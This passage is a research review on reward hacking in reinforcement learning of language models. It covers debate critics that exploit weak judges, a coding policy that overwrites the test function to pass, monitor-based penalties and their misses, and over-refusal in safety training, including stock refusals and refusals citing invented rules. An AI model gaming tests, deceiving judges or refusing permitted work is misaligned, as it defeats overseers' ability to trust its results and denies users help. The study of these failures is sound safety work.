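*Research update: RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy uplift alongside judge hacking* (Wells, Velja and colleagues, 2026) reports a more mixed result from a separate experiment. With a weak judge, debate again produced more accurate answers than the judge alone, but the judge rejected more and more correct answers as training continued. In the longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first, then denounce it in the final turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

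The solver may have kept improving because the judge still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones. The experiment used one random seed, and the solver could already answer most of the problems.

It is less clear whether the critic has to learn during training. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) describes a test that uses less compute because it selects among sampled answers and criticisms instead of training a model. On programming problems, selecting answers by the judge's score alone made them less accurate, and adding a critic removed this effect. Also selecting the most damaging criticisms brought no clear further gain. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a fixed critic was no better than having no critic.

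The amount of optimisation may explain the difference. Arcadia Alignment selected the best of at most 20 answers, whereas reinforcement learning gives a policy thousands of opportunities to learn what a fixed critic overlooks. The test also covered only 28 questions, too few to detect a small benefit.

None of these experiments involved refusals. In safety training, a critic might help with hybrid answers by pointing out the harmful content that follows the opening refusal. But it would also earn reward for persuading the judge that a harmless explanation was dangerous. That could increase over-refusal, particularly because a safety judge has no correct answer to check the claim against.

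### A critic trained with the policy

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made it harder for a critic to succeed by making false claims. The critic names one specific error that an answer probably contains, such as a wrong date in a biography or an input on which a program fails. An external checker then tests the claim. If the error is real, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the policy gets 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed. The critic and the policy are separate models, and both learn from the results.

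In eight-sentence biographies written by an 8-billion-parameter model, the share of correct facts rose from 65% to 89%, using 77,000 checks. Checking every fact took 439,000 checks and gave 87%. Training against a fixed reward model gave only 72%.

Wu and colleagues also froze the critic to test whether its training mattered. On programming problems, the share of the frozen critic's proposed tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The final policy solved 92.1% of a benchmark's 164 problems with the frozen critic and 93.3% with the trained one, compared with 91.5% before training. The two policies differ by about two problems, so the fall in detection is stronger evidence that training the critic mattered.

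In the biography task, a smaller policy achieved slightly better factual precision with the frozen critic than with the trained one (82.5% against 81.7%), but it did so by writing less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, down from 19.6 before training, whereas the trained critic raised the average to 21.6. A policy in safety training could similarly avoid criticism by refusing, so a developer would need to reward helpful content separately.

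The method depends on the checker. When Wu and colleagues replaced its verdicts with random ones, precision fell to 60.7%, slightly below the starting level. The checker could consult Wikipedia for biographies, but refusal training has no comparable reference for judging whether a partly cautious answer reveals too much. If another language model checked the critic's claims, the policy could exploit that model's errors.

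### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

A developer who knows what a trick looks like can use a second model, called a monitor, to flag answers that use it, then reduce the reward for those answers or discard them before the update. A programming experiment from December 2025 compared these options. The policy, Qwen3 4B, earned 3 points for code that passed the tests and 0.5 for correct formatting. It could also pass by overwriting the function that ran the tests. Without a monitor, the policy learned this trick in every run, and the trained policies used it on 79% of new problems.

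A perfect monitor reduced the trick to about 0% of answers with penalties and 0.9% with discarding. The resulting policies programmed at least as well as those trained without the loophole.

When Claude Haiku 4.5 was the monitor, only about half of its verdicts during training were correct, but it caught most of the tricks. Penalising flagged answers therefore still gave some protection, whereas the policy learned the trick in two of the three runs that discarded flagged answers. The monitor also flagged many honest answers, so both methods left the policy worse at programming than it was when trained with a more accurate monitor.

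A penalty also has to allow for the monitor's misses. In one failed run, the monitor missed a tenth of the tricks. A trick earned 3.5 points if the monitor missed it and 0.5 if the monitor caught it, so the average was

0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

An honest but incorrect program earned only 0.5, so the trick would have been worth using unless a caught trick earned less than about 0.17.

If the monitor discards most of a batch, the few tricks it misses make up a larger share of what remains and have more influence on the update. Discarding also does nothing to discourage related habits. Policies continued to redefine the test function in otherwise correct answers, even when a perfect monitor removed every successful trick.

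In safety training, a monitor could flag answers that refuse and then comply. False alarms would penalise good answers to harmless requests, and could be common, as they were with GPT-4o-mini in Lee and colleagues' audit.

### Early stopping and retraining the judge

Early stopping limits how far the policy can drift from the answers on which the judge was reliable. However, Kenton and colleagues point out that a developer who doesn't have the true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks. Stopping the judge-only run at its peak would give an accuracy only 2.1 points below debate's, so much of debate's practical value is that the developer does not have to find the peak.

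To use early stopping in refusal training, people would have to find the stopping point by labelling answers from successive versions of the policy. If missed harm rose from 0.5% to 1% of answers to harmful prompts, they would need to label about 4,700 answers from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a rise in over-refusal from 20% to 30% would take only about 290 from each. Early stopping is therefore more practical as a safeguard against common needless refusals than against rare harmful answers.

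Retraining lets the judge learn from the policy's new answers. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested this over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, a gold judge with 7 billion parameters compared pairs of the latest policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. The researchers trained a much smaller judge on these comparisons, then optimised a policy against it.

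Overoptimisation tended to decrease with each round, but some remained after the fourth. For most versions of the method, the gains shrank after the third round. This fits Gao and colleagues' estimate that the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of stages, which implies that going from three stages to four adds less than half as much as going from one to two.

Training each new judge on all the comparisons collected so far worked much better than using only some of them. Restarting from the original policy in every round was also reliable, whereas policies that continued from an earlier round often failed to recover from early overoptimisation. Retraining the judge might therefore not be enough to correct a policy that has already learned to give a stock refusal during safety training.

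*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proposes updating the judge without new labels, by giving more weight to the original comparisons whose answers the current policy is more likely to produce. This led to a higher final reward than standard training, which levelled off. But reweighting can only use answers already in the data. If the original policy never wrote a refusal that cited an invented rule, for example, none of the old labels would cover one.

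Wolf and colleagues trained a policy with 410 million parameters on general instructions, so their results may not hold for refusals or larger models.

### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge may score single answers inconsistently but still recognise the better of two. Kenton and colleagues tested whether judging answers in pairs makes the judge harder to exploit. They showed the judge two solutions to the same problem and gave a reward of 1 to the one it chose and 0 to the other. The policy exploited the judge faster than when the judge scored solutions separately, because the judge's choices depended on more than correctness.

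This may happen because a pairwise judge has to choose a winner even when both answers are equally good. Two correct refusals might each score 0.98 when judged separately, which gives no reason to prefer either. In a comparison, one gets the full reward, perhaps because it contains a phrase the judge favours.

Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, nevertheless recommend that judges in safety training compare answers instead of scoring each one alone. They argue that scores for single answers are hard to verify and vary with context, which makes them vulnerable to reward hacking. Their judge prefers the answer that better redirects the user to safe, related information when the request is harmful, and the answer that better complies when it is harmless.

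A second model, the attacker, learns at the same time to rewrite the requests without changing their intent. It earns reward when the policy helps with a harmful request or deflects a harmless one, so the training prompts test for both errors. Paulus and colleagues report that the resulting policies were more helpful and more resistant to attacks.

Besides judging answers in pairs, this method differs from the earlier self-play method of Liu, Jiang and colleagues in using separate models for attack and defence, different goals for the attacker and a different training algorithm, so its improvement over that method cannot be credited to pairwise judging alone. In each experiment, a single language model makes all the judgments, with different instructions for each task. A hybrid answer, which opens with a refusal and then gives harmful content, can still win the comparison if the judge does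 not detect that content.
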